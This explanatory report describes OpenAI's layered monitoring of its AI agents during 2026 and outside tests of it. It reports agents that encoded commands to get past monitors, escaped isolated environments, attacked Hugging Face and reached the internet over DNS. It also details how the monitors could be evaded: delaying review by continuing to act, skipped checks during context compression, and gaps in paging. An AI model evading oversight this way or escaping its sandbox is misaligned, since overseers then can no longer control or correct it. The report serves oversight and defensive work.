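OpenAI's system is the most fully described example of a cascade built to catch misconduct by the agents themselves. OpenAI developed it in three steps during 2026, mostly changing when the monitor checks a run and which runs it covers.

In March, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. The monitor received everything the agent had read and done, including its reasoning. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI had found agents that encoded commands to get around monitors and tried to upload files to the public internet.

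METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later tested this monitoring for three weeks. The Spanish-language news site Diario TI reports that they examined the version in use until July 21. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could delay review indefinitely by continuing to act. The system did not check a run when the agent's software compressed its context, so about 10% of the coding traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. Two settings controlled by the client software could also turn off monitoring for new agents.

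The study was a pilot, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential. Even so, it shows that the timing of a monitor's reviews needs as much protection as the monitor's log. An agent should not be able to influence when its next review happens. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

Coverage was an even larger problem. The July attack on Hugging Face began in cybersecurity evaluations where, as Diario TI reports, OpenAI had not turned on its monitors for misaligned behavior. In August, OpenAI described a new system in which activation classifiers run on every token the model produces and pass anything they flag to increasingly expensive automated investigators. These examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the worrying behavior.

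OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that it covers all use of GPT-6 Astra, and all tool-using training and evaluation of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute the monitoring uses.

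In the worked example, a monitor that used the same model as the agent and reread the full history every five actions would read 550,000 tokens. That is 22% of what the agent reads, which gives a sense of how much monitoring 20% allows. OpenAI has not published how it divides the compute between its stages, but the 20% figure is consistent with running probes on every token and a large model that reads only at intervals.

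### The four layers of October 2026

On October 29, OpenAI published a fuller description of the system. The table follows the account in NDTV Profit, with details from Diario TI.

| Layer | What it reads | When it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | the model's internal activity | first, except on the most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic | passes on whatever it flags, plus a random 5% of the rest |
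| 1: reviewer model | the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | on cases from layer 0; for the exempt traffic, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent's context is summarized | looks for deception, unauthorized actions and manipulated evaluations |
| 2: investigating agents | the agent's available history across context windows | when the reviewer flags something | reconstruct events and run code in isolation to check the evidence |
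| 3: automated investigation | network logs, system records and past incidents, compared with the transcript | on sensitive work, after layer 2 | decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms at that stage. It includes the random 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. The two kinds of traffic that skip the probes go directly to the reviewer, so OpenAI pays for a language model to read all of that traffic.

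"Turn" may mean more here than a single pass through the loop. If OpenAI uses the word as Bolin does, to mean everything up to the agent's final reply, a check at the end of each turn could still come long after a harmful action. The extra check when the context is summarized partly reduces this delay, and OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes for this traffic.

Layer 3 uses network logs, which can show events that the agent's transcript may lack, such as a connection that a script opened. Reading these logs for every action would take a lot of compute, and most connections are harmless. OpenAI consults them only after two earlier stages have found something suspicious, which limits both the compute and the number of ambiguous records that need an explanation.

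False alarms still limit how OpenAI can use the system. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only when paging is on. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page someone at any hour. Alerts from other work page people during business hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal coding traffic. The company has enough compute to monitor all this traffic, but it can't yet ask people to respond to every alarm.

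SecurityWeek reported in August that responders had to pause an activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. By October, some critical alerts could pause the work automatically, and OpenAI was developing a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. An automatic pause helps when nobody reads the alert, but it also means that false alarms at night can stop someone's work.

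A smaller monitor would use less compute but miss more cases. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on its smaller relatives, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol, which explains part of the difference, and it published no detection rates.

If a model earns less reward during training when its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training sample triggers a monitor, and keeps the sample in the training data. The monitors run in the background, so training doesn't wait for an investigation, but a harmful action may already have run when the alert arrives.

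OpenAI uses a reduced version of its monitor for some outside customers of its most capable models. This version can pause a conversation and alert a business customer's own security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI also honors agreements not to retain customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context. For these customers, privacy limits the monitoring more than the price of storage does.

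### The Hugging Face replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded behavior of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result.

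The dates in OpenAI's earlier report are consistent with the claim. OpenAI wrote in August that the agents had regained internet access by July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. It actually detected them on July 19, when a conventional security alert flagged unusual use of credentials. The replay therefore shows a large improvement, but much of it comes from running any monitor at all, because the misalignment monitors were off during the original evaluation.

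During its investigation, OpenAI also improved its monitor's ability to recognize the types of behavior involved in this incident. If the October system includes those improvements, the replay tested it on a case its designers had already studied, which would have made detection easier. The alert would also have helped only if someone responded in time. Under the October paging rules, an alert from an evaluation on a Friday evening could wait until Monday morning, which is longer than 30 hours.

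The September case is better evidence because it happened during a live training run. A model used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, according to OpenAI, the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

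OpenAI also pages people around the clock only for this kind of work, so the response would probably have been slower for other work. The company has not published how many escapes the system missed or how many false alarms people reviewed in the same period. The model had already reached the internet when the alert went out, so the monitor shortened the incident but did not prevent it.
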